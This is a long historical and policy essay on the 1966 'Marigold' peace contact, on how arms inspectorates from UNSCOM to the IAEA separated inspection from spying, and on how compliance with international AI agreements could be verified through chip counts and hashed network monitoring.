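Lewandowski arrived in Saigon as commissioner in April 1966. He later told the American historian James Hershberg, who interviewed him for about fifty hours, that Rapacki had secretly allowed him to look for chances for peace outside his commission work. Hershberg published many of the documents on the contact, which the Americans code-named Marigold, in the National Security Archive's *Who Murdered "Marigold"?* (2012).

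An earlier Polish attempt had gone badly. *Mission Impossible?*, the prologue to Hershberg's book on Marigold, quotes the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, telling the American envoy Averell Harriman in December 1965 that the Americans were behaving like bandits but Poland would help if they really wanted peace. A week later, Ho Chi Minh told Michałowski in Hanoi that the Americans must "piss off".

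In late June 1966 Lewandowski returned from Hanoi and spoke to Giovanni D'Orlandi, the Italian ambassador in Saigon, who told Lodge about a "very specific peace offer". President Johnson called it the most convincing peace feeler he had received as president, but the contact soon lapsed. In November D'Orlandi and the Italian foreign minister persuaded Harriman, over lunch in Rome, to try again before Lewandowski's next trip north. Rusk agreed but warned Lodge that he was not yet convinced Lewandowski could provide an effective channel to Hanoi.

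Lodge and Lewandowski met at D'Orlandi's apartment on 14 November and again soon afterwards. Lodge proposed separating the end of the bombing from whatever Hanoi did in return, so that Hanoi would not appear to have given in to force. The two sides would secretly agree on a set of steps, the United States would stop bombing, and after an interval both would carry out the rest. Lodge also said the United States would accept a neutral South Vietnam and withdraw its troops within six months of peace.

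Lewandowski's telegrams, in the National Security Archive collection, record the limits of this offer. According to the telegrams, the Americans would stop bombing only if it produced progress, and nobody should expect them to submit to Hanoi's Four Points.

The Polish government passed this on with some changes. Rapacki hurried to a party congress in Sofia, where on 19 November he gave Lodge's proposals to Nguyen Duy Trinh, North Vietnam's foreign minister. Trinh was surprised and asked whether Lewandowski had reported them accurately. He also wanted them in writing, but Rapacki refused to hand over a formal paper, so Michałowski dictated a text, which Trinh's interpreter wrote out by hand. The Poles left out Lodge's offer to consider practical steps to overcome Hanoi's distrust. They also left out his remark that an "East-central European source" had suggested the six-month deadline.

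Warsaw's own commentary for Hanoi made the American position sound better than it was. In it, the Poles called the bombing halt unconditional and said Lodge had in effect accepted the main foundations of the Four Points. This was helpful advocacy by people who wanted Hanoi to say yes, but it meant Hanoi was partly responding to a Polish interpretation.

Pham Van Dong received Lewandowski on 25 November and told him that if the Americans were ready to confirm what Lodge had said, they could do so directly to the North Vietnamese ambassador in Warsaw. Lewandowski was to deliver this message without naming Pham Van Dong, and Hanoi would deny everything if the news leaked. Three days later Pham Van Dong said that the Americans should stop bombing anyway, but that this was not a condition for the Warsaw meeting.

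### The ten points

On 1 December Lewandowski read Lodge his own summary of the American position and asked him to confirm it. D'Orlandi's telegrams to Rome give the ten points, in substance, as follows:

1. The United States sincerely wants a peaceful solution through political negotiations.
2. Negotiations would not mean North Vietnam's surrender, and the present status quo in the South would change to take account of the interests of America's opponents.
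3. The United States does not want to stay in South Vietnam permanently, and its offer to withdraw troops and remove bases deserves attention.
4. It will discuss proposals on every major problem, from a ceasefire to the withdrawal of its forces.
5. It will not oppose a South Vietnamese government that comes from free elections open to everyone, and it will accept controls on the voting.
6. The Vietnamese themselves will decide on reunification, once there is peace and the South has representative institutions.
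7. The United States will respect the complete neutrality of South Vietnam.
8. It will stop bombing the North if this helps to bring peace, without suggesting that the bombing forced Hanoi to negotiate or requiring Hanoi to admit having troops in the South.
9. It will never accept reunification under military pressure from the North.
10. It will never declare its acceptance of the communist side's published four-point or five-point programmes.

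Lewandowski then gave Lodge the proposal for a meeting in Warsaw. When Lodge asked who had authorised it, Lewandowski broke his instructions by naming Pham Van Dong. He left this out of his telegram to Warsaw and described the talk as "strictly according to Your instructions".

The three men also recorded Lodge's answer differently. Lodge wrote that much of the summary was in the spirit of American policy, but that he had to ask his government. D'Orlandi noted slight reservations about points 2 and 8. Lewandowski reported that Lodge replied positively but had to contact the president, and did not mention the reservations. Warsaw therefore had reason to think Washington was closer to agreement than it was.

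Lewandowski had also told Lodge that the United States should stop bombing "independent of everything". Lodge did not ask what he meant, and Lewandowski chose not to explain.

### The meeting that did not happen

The next day American aircraft attacked targets on the outskirts of Hanoi. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *2 December 1966 Something Big Has Happened* shows that the New York Times reported the raid on its front page. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 2* calls these the first strikes on Hanoi since mid-August, but Hershberg says the area had been spared for more than five months. On 3 December the Poles protested that the attack endangered the meeting. The same day, Washington accepted the ten points subject to "important differences of interpretation", a qualification that could apply to almost any of the points.

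On 6 December the American ambassador, John Gronouski, was with Rapacki at the Polish foreign ministry. The North Vietnamese ambassador, Do Phat Quang, was waiting at his embassy, a short walk away, but the two ambassadors never met. A special emissary had flown in from Hanoi with guidance so sensitive that his wife had sewn it into his vest.

The Poles complained that the Americans were bombing to put pressure on Hanoi. The Office of the Historian's *335. Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* records the American reply that only military considerations determined the pattern of bombing, subject to things like the weather. This may well have been true, but Hanoi could not tell a raid delayed by weather from one timed to put pressure on it. American aircraft struck the Hanoi area again on 13 and 14 December, and the Poles broke off the exchange.

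Washington then ordered an end to bombing around Hanoi, but the order did not revive the talks. In the Office of the Historian's *351. Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*, Rapacki hopes that the order is more than a gambit to start negotiations, and says he would like to find a better way to begin them.

### Had Hanoi agreed?

Johnson later called Marigold a "dry creek" and said the Poles had put the cart before the horse and then had no horse. He cited the North Vietnamese ambassador's failure to appear on 6 December. Rusk called the affair a "sham" and, relying on a Hungarian defector, described Lewandowski as an intelligence agent acting on his own. British officials, who studied the affair in 1967, were more polite but also thought Poland had probably never had a clear mandate to arrange a meeting.

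The Pentagon's analysts disagreed even before anyone could read the communist papers. They thought Hanoi had most likely agreed, because the Poles would have badly damaged their standing with Washington, Rome and Moscow if the story had turned out to be invented.

The analysts were right. Lewandowski's two telegrams record Pham Van Dong's consent, and he sent them before anything had gone wrong that he might need to excuse. A Vietnamese history by Luu Van Loi and Nguyen Anh Vu independently confirms that Pham Van Dong gave it. According to *International Peace Initiatives*, that history draws selectively on Hanoi's internal records. Hanoi would also have had little reason to send an emissary to Warsaw for a meeting it had not approved.

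But Hanoi had agreed to less than a settlement. Pham Van Dong promised a positive attitude if the Americans took a promising position. Lewandowski's telegrams from Hanoi refer to Lodge's views but do not mention a list of ten points, so it is unclear whether Pham Van Dong had approved the wording of the ten points. Lewandowski may have overstated how closely the two sides agreed, but he did not invent Hanoi's willingness to meet.

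### Did the bombing end a real chance?

Hershberg argues that the United States probably missed an opportunity to start winding down its part in the war, though he blames mistakes by all three governments. The evidence for a lost meeting is strong. The ambassador was still waiting four days after the raid of 2 December, so that attack alone had not ended Hanoi's interest. The later raids more likely caused the final break, but Washington's reservation about interpretation and the Poles' handling of the meeting had already caused a week's delay.

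The evidence for a lost peace is much weaker. The State Department's summary *Vietnam IV* recounts that Hanoi had publicly insisted on an unconditional end to the bombing and acceptance of the Four Points. Lewandowski expected Hanoi to demand the bombing halt as soon as the Americans had confirmed their position, and the talks could have broken down at that point. Pham Van Dong was still trying to find out whether Washington would deal with the National Liberation Front. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told Rapacki in Sofia that Hanoi had to consider the mood of the people fighting in the South.

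Forty years later, Lewandowski still believed that the war could have ended six or seven years sooner. A more modest estimate is that direct talks might have begun in December 1966 instead of in Paris in 1968. The failure probably made those later talks harder to arrange, because each side thought the other had acted in bad faith.

### Checking a partisan messenger

Washington had good reason to be suspicious of Polish offers of talks. Poland was helping North Vietnam fight, and an offer could have been a way to obtain a pause in the bombing or find out how much the Americans would concede. American files from those years, catalogued with the UT CREEES's *Intelligence Information Cable Regarding Ambassadorial Perspective on End to Vietnam War* (2022), include a 103-page report by eight Polish army specialists whose job was to judge whether Polish equipment suited the war in Vietnam and to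 obtain samples of American equipment. But without Poland's ties to Hanoi, a Pole would not have got two and a half hours with Pham Van Dong. Hanoi had as little reason to trust Seaborn, though it could be sure that his messages came from Washington.

Secrecy made the problem worse. Hanoi wanted Lewandowski to present its offer as his own and was ready to disown it. Lewandowski also asked Lodge to keep Washington from trying other channels, in case they caused misunderstandings. This was a sensible way to protect a secret, but someone who had made up the offer would have asked for the same thing.

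D'Orlandi provided a partial check in Saigon. He attended the meetings and kept his own record, so he could have corrected either man. Nobody from a third country sat in when Lewandowski saw Pham Van Dong, or when Rapacki saw Trinh. Trinh's request for a written text shows that he also wanted something firmer than a spoken account, but he could not tell from a text the Poles dictated what they had left out.

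Lodge could have given Lewandowski a signed statement to deliver word for word. Hanoi could have answered with a signal arranged in advance, such as an agreed sentence in a radio broadcast, which would have proved that the offer came from its leaders without admitting anything in public. Either method carried some risk of a leak. In Maneli's case, Lodge would have needed only one conversation to test Nhu's story. Warsaw had allowed Maneli to see Lodge if Lodge asked, but he never did.

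The Warsaw meeting would have been the best check on Lewandowski. The Americans had to concede very little for it, since Hanoi had not made it conditional on a bombing halt, and a few minutes with the North Vietnamese ambassador would have shown whether he had instructions. But Washington and Hanoi left the arrangements to the Polish foreign ministry, whose word the meeting was supposed to test. If they had also fixed a time and place through D'Orlandi, Johnson could not have taken the ambassador's failure to appear on 6 December as proof that the Poles had made it all up.

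## How have later inspectorates tried to separate inspection from spying?

The truce commissions let each government decide what its delegates did with the information they gathered. Later inspectorates adopted stricter rules, partly because a state that expects inspectors to spy may never let them in.

### Why the fear of spying can prevent an agreement

The Korean inspections failed after they had begun, but many others never begin. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors would see more than they came to check. For example, someone searching a base for banned missiles also learns how well it is guarded. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why rivals keep arming when both could stop, keep the same balance of power and save the money. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat,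 but they reply that a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors go anywhere at any time.

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Transparency requires enough access that the chance of detection makes the inspected state prefer to comply. Security requires limiting access so that what the inspectors learn doesn't help the inspecting state so much that it would rather attack or rearm than keep the agreement. If the minimum access needed for transparency exceeds the maximum that security allows, no agreement is possible, even if both states would have gained from one. This can happen without bad faith, because a government that fully intends to keep its word may then discover that its inspectors' reports have made an attack much easier.

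A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a host state would gain 40 by secretly building a banned weapon and lose 60 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent, because at that point the expected loss (0.4 × 60) equals the expected gain (0.6 × 40). The inspecting state values the agreement at 50. Its satellites alone would detect cheating 20 per cent of the time, and an attack based on what they show would be worth 35. For every ten percentage points that inspections add to the chance of detection, they also reveal enough about the host's defences to make an attack worth 2.5 more.

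| Access (all figures invented) | Chance of detection | Host's expected result from cheating | Value of an attack (agreement is worth 50) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | +20 | 35 | The host cheats |
| Inspectors go anywhere | 90% | −50 | 52.5 | The host fears attack and refuses |
| Inspectors visit agreed buildings | 60% | −20 | 45 | The agreement holds |

In this example, any chance of detection between 40 and 80 per cent would work. But narrower access would not make every agreement workable. If each extra ten points of detection made an attack worth 10 more, an attack would already be worth 55 at the 40 per cent needed to deter cheating. This is likely when a state keeps its banned weapons beside its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many rounds and lets the host shut the inspectors out before it starts to arm, but it has the same two limits.

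The United States and the Soviet Union narrowed access in this way for the INF treaty of 1987, which abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later asked for access to just one production plant, where a sensor would show whether each missile leaving was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. They accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

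Inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to enforce any limits on armies and air forces, but Britain resisted. British stocks of war material had run low, and France relied on a British guarantee against Germany, so ministers did not want the French to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so nobody needed inspectors to count them.

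Another possible solution is a neutral inspectorate that tells the rival only whether the host is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate, and that a host may fear its enemy has infiltrated it, a fear that was justified in Iraq.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. According to the Washington Institute, the council set broad policy and let UNSCOM decide how to carry it out. But governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying them, and UNSCOM depended on a few of those governments for aerial photographs and code-breaking.

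UNSCOM needed that help because Iraq was good at hiding things. A press report republished by Global Policy Forum describes a special UNSCOM unit that studied how Iraq anticipated inspections. In February 1996 the unit began using the commission's Baghdad headquarters to listen to Iraqi radio traffic. Time reports that inspectors also carried scanners around the country in backpacks, and that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence. The other report credits the United States with supplying the equipment. Both countries may have contributed.

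By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, thought the backpacks had become too dangerous because the Iraqis might search an inspector. The following year, according to a Wall Street Journal story reported in The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, the inspectors used an American device that sent intercepted messages by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back to UNSCOM. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that once the Americans were in charge, only foreign staff with US security clearances could take part. UNSCOM had at first used borrowed equipment to look for weapons, but it was now hosting an operation whose results it could not see in full.

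American intelligence ran a second operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they hid antennas in the equipment that picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News reported that they did this without permission. UNSCOM had asked for help with the radio intercepts, but the hidden antennas had nothing to do with its work.

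Ritter made a more serious charge, that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during an attempted coup against Saddam Hussein in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. CBS noted that he did not prove all his claims. The evidence for the eavesdropping is much stronger because American officials confirmed part of it.

### Disclosure and denial

On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, the Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the Americans eavesdrop in order to undermine the Iraqi government. Butler responded, "Are we spies? Absolutely not," as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

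American officials admitted more than Butler did. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that they acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons, and that they denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), published the next day, reports that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed.

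In its defence, the administration said that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment and that UN resolutions called on governments to provide intelligence. It also blamed Iraq for using the organisations that protected its leaders to hide weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

This defence has some merit. Anyone listening to the people hiding the weapons would also have heard about Saddam's bodyguards, because the Special Security Office both hid the weapons and guarded Saddam. But the Americans could have destroyed what UNSCOM did not need. They kept it while trying to bring down the Iraqi government, and the press reported that it helped them choose targets for the December bombing. It hardly mattered to Baghdad whether they had collected it as a by-product.

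Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a study by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam understood the danger. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. Senior Americans took this as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

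Fear of spying explains Iraq's obstruction from 1996 to 1998 better than its obstruction in the early years. Coe and Vaynman go too far in suggesting that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. By their own account, Iraq concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to start again once sanctions ended.

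UNSCOM's inspectors had left just before the December bombing and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return. These changes were a direct response to what had gone wrong under UNSCOM. But Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, and the United States invaded four months later. In the meantime, American intelligence had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe that conclusion as almost entirely presumption, since Iraq had been so skilled at concealment in the past that nobody was reassured by a lack of evidence.

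FAIR, an American media-criticism group, complained that by 2002 some newspapers that had established the spying as fact in 1999 were describing it as an Iraqi accusation.

### The rules of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Both employ their inspectors directly. The IAEA's statute and the convention forbid inspectors to take instructions from any government, a rule that also binds UN staff.

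Under this rule, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates in Korea could not have openly taken orders from Chinese officers. The rule would also have barred Canada's arrangement in Vietnam, where Ottawa told its delegates which allies to keep informed. It does much less to stop someone secretly working for an intelligence service, because that person is already breaking the rules. Neither inspectorate has a national security service's means of finding such people. The OPCW also limits most staff to about seven years, so many inspectors must expect to look for work at home afterwards, often with the government that nominated them.

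A host state can therefore refuse individual inspectors, whereas South Korea had demanded that whole teams leave. The IAEA sends each state the names of the inspectors it proposes, and the state may reject any of them or withdraw its acceptance later. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board of governors. The convention gives states a similar right, but they cannot remove an inspector from a team once they have been notified of its visit. However, a state with something to hide can use its right of refusal to exclude the best inspectors.

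Confidentiality rules govern what happens to information after inspectors collect it. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets and request only the information it needs. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them but not take copies to Vienna. The OPCW classifies the information it receives, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. Under such rules, doing what the Americans did with UNSCOM's intercepts would be a breach. But the rules cannot stop theft by outsiders. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

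The convention also guards against hidden antennas by letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment when they arrive and keep out anything that does not match the approved description. This safeguard depends on the host's technicians being able to recognise a modified device.

Managed access, by contrast, limits what inspectors can see, so it protects the host even if one of them is a spy. The Korean armistice had a basic version, but the convention has much more detailed rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice on another's territory. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present. It can also have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector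 to a room.

A dishonest host could use the same measures to hide a violation. The convention therefore requires that a host limiting access make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to say how well this would work in a real dispute.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets the agency visit more places than the standard agreement does, also provides for managed access. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, so neither that protection nor the wider access was in use when Iran's dispute with the agency reached a crisis.

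### Iran's accusations since 2025

Iran first objected to the information the IAEA was receiving. On 31 May 2025 the agency reported on suspected nuclear work at four undeclared locations. Iran's reply, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), argued that the main findings came from documents supplied by Israel, which had sabotaged its facilities and assassinated its scientists. Iran also defended its removal of several inspectors as a "sovereign prerogative".

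This complaint was about bias, not spying. An inspectorate looking for undeclared sites can hardly ignore tips from a state's enemies, who have the strongest motive to look for them. It can check the tips. The agency had also found uranium particles for which Iran's only explanation was sabotage. But an agency that uses Israeli intelligence to decide what to ask will struggle to convince Iran that it passes nothing back to Israel.

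A few days later Iran alleged just that. Its intelligence ministry claimed to have captured secret Israeli files. According to the Fars news agency, quoted by TASS, they showed that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel, along with the names of nuclear scientists who were later killed. Such a leak would have been worse than anything the Americans did through UNSCOM. But the documents that Iran initially published did not prove it. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* points out that they were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency. An Iranian outlet identified "Ali", the envoy's correspondent in one exchange, as an IAEA representative, but Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) calls this unsubstantiated. Both newspapers are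 Israeli, but Iran had every reason to publish its best evidence.

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, made his own accusation on 9 June, saying that Iran had obtained and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) quotes the agency as claiming "conclusive evidence" of this. If this is true, Iran was spying on its inspectors, as UN officials suspected Iraq of doing in the 1990s. An inspectorate that cannot keep its files from one member may not be able to keep them from others.

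On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a small incident at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. After an inspection there on 14 May, two inspectors took some pages describing the interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's workplace at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and apologised the next day. In August Iran called the removal a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors. The agency replied that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that there had been no breach of confidentiality.

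The agency is probably right that this was an oversight, and nothing it or Iran has published suggests that the pages reached another government. Iran also waited eleven weeks after the agency's letter before objecting. But American aircraft had bombed Fordow in the meantime, so a misplaced description of its interior looked much more serious in August than it had in May.

Attempts to restart inspections have gone badly. In August 2025 Iran proposed to consider each inspection request separately, while the agency insisted that its legal rights could not be suspended. They reached an agreement in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared it terminated that November after the board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable"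 because of threats and attacks, as PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports. Later that month the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

By November 2026 the agency had still not returned to the bombed sites. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the sites until it condemned the attacks on them. Rahman (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, reports his claim that the suspension was a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy.

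Fear of leaks is therefore only one of Iran's stated reasons, and a convenient one for a government that may have uranium to hide. But Iran still raises it. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran expressed concern about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. An inspector would know things worth that reward, and could still sell them even though secrecy agreements make this an offence against the agency's rules.

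The uranium itself is the most difficult problem, because inspectors need to know where it is to check it, and the United States and Israel would need the same information to bomb it. When it last had access, the agency counted 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and under its own guidelines it should check such material every month. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began in June 2025. Managed access can hide a machine's design from inspectors, but it cannot easily hide the location they are visiting.

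The political scientist Austin Long anticipated this in 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with the United States and other powers, in an article headed "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal". Coe and Vaynman cite him to explain why that year's agreement provided for thorough monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases. The agency has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, and it could limit knowledge of the uranium's location to a handful of people. Iran would still have to trust every one of them while the American president was publicly threatening to attack again.

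## What could inspectors learn at AI laboratories and data centres, and how can access be limited?

No international agreement yet sends inspectors into AI laboratories or data centres. Several jurisdictions have binding AI rules of their own, but schemes for checking on a rival state exist only as designs, prototypes and a few pilot projects.

Two long studies from July 2025 describe most of the options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

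An agreement might require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or ban training runs above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on computing as a stand-in for better rules, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write them. Under any such rule, a verifier must establish that AI chips are used as declared, that those uses are permitted, and that there are no large undeclared uses.

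### What an inspector could take away

The best-known secret at these sites is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The sites also hold other secrets, which leak in different ways.

| Secret | Can someone copy it? | Can a visitor see it? | Can a visitor remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, with a connection to the machines | No, only the servers that hold them | No |
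| Training methods | Yes, as code or documents | Only on a screen or on paper | Often, because the main idea may be short |
| Chip counts and layout | Yes, from inventories or photographs | Yes | Roughly |
| Customer data | Yes | Only on a screen | A name or a contract, but not the bulk of it |
| Military workloads | Yes, from files and logs | Perhaps a guarded room, but not the work itself | That they exist, and where |
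| Security weaknesses | Yes, from network plans | Some, such as cameras, doors and cables | Yes |

Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that inspectors using only their own senses would learn anything highly sensitive by walking through a data centre. They would see the building's layout, its hardware and how the machines connect, which is what they would be there to check. This is convincing for model weights and customer data, but less so for security weaknesses, since a visitor could help a saboteur by noting where the cameras point and where the cables leave the building. Iran's anger over a few pages describing the interior of Fordow shows how sensitive such details become after an attack.

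Baker and colleagues consider lists of who owns how many chips much less sensitive than records of what the chips did. They admit that an enemy could use the lists to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Those two states could deter each other, however, and a weaker state might reasonably refuse to disclose such information, as Iran has.

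Military computing is the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI hardware next to other sensitive equipment, so that inspecting one doesn't expose the other. For armies that want to hide their chips, they suggest that inspectors check and seal containers of hardware, which the army then moves to an undisclosed place. Sensors inside could keep reporting, but their data might reveal the location. If a sensor records the exact time of a loud noise, an analyst can compare it with recordings made elsewhere and work out where the sensor is.

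### A terabyte and a page

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and inspectors may send out one report of one kilobyte each day. The weights are a billion times larger than the report, so an inspector who used every report to smuggle out a piece of the model would need about 2.7 million years to send all of it.

Limiting how much data inspectors can send out does not reliably protect a training method. A page of plain text is about three kilobytes, so an inspector who can send one kilobyte a day could send out a one-page description of a valuable method in three days. If inspectors could send only a single yes or no each day, the page would take 24,000 answers, or about 66 years, but an inspector who had read it could still remember the main idea and describe it at home.

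A strict limit on outgoing data protects weights very well, as long as the monitored line is the only way out, but it protects methods only if no person reads them. A verifier still has to check the methods because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a developer could use its training code to get around the rules. They would prefer software to examine that code without human involvement.

### How a data centre differs from a port

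Looking at a chip establishes much less than looking at a weapon did. A Polish officer on the docks at Pusan could tell a tank from a truck, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or forecasting the weather. Theft is also different, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas an officer who described a tank to Warsaw gave it only information about the tank.

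Private companies, rather than armies, run most of the sites. One building may hold the data of many customers who have nothing to do with the agreement and would not have consented to an inspection.

The comparison holds better for where inspectors would be stationed. The Korean armistice required weapons to enter through ten ports so that a few officers could watch them. A data centre exchanges information with the outside world over a limited number of links, and the most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A verifier could therefore monitor the links and the factories without having to monitor every chip in person.

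Inspectors in the 1950s also could not examine something and then prove that they had forgotten it. A computer can come close, because both parties can check that its memory has been wiped.

### Counting chips

The simplest design would apply the port system to hardware. Each party declares which AI chips it owns and where they are. The verifier picks some at random, and inspectors check whether they are there. Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with cameras and hard-to-copy identification marks to cover the time between visits.

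Inspectors would not need to see many chips. If a state had declared 100,000 and secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere, checking 300 at random would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Random checks can't find undeclared chips. The verifier would need factory records, satellite images or intelligence to find those. Chips that companies sold before the agreement would be hard to trace.

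A successful count proves that the hardware is where its owner said it was, but doesn't show what the hardware has been doing. Inspectors also learn how much hardware there is, where it is and some of the layout.

Physical inspection is the most mature of the designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Because there are already millions of AI chips, Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check each site thoroughly at first, then check later changes to the equipment and make occasional random visits.

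*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement would also have to specify which chips it covers. The study includes specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, and it assesses only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Such objections helped to close the inspection sites in Korea, even though inspectors could physically count what came through the southern ports.

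### Recording network traffic

To find out what the chips are doing, a verifier could record the data going in and out of the building, but the recording would contain the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from a good hash to the data.

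Their design works as follows.

1. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world runs through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the spare parts of each packet's address label, where someone might hide a message. It uses random numbers that the host and the verifier generate together, so neither can control them.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a code.
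4. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. The host watches the same line through a glass splitter that needs no power or software, and can confirm that nothing else is on it.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks to check what they stand for. The host supplies the original data to a secure facility, where computers compare it with the work the host declared.

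The verifier does not have to check every record. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The glass splitter lets both parties read everything on the line to the verifier, and neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. In Korea, one side had to trust what it could not see, no matter who ran a delegation's communications.

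The gateway records only what passes through the cables, so a host could still run a banned project inside the building and try to slip the results out in traffic that looks normal. It could, for example, hide information in tiny variations in a chatbot's answers. Each answer would carry very little, but a large data centre produces a great many. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, with every chip busy and the host controlling all the answers, a one-terabyte model could get out in under three days. The limit on outgoing data in the earlier example is therefore much weaker for a building that also serves millions of customers.

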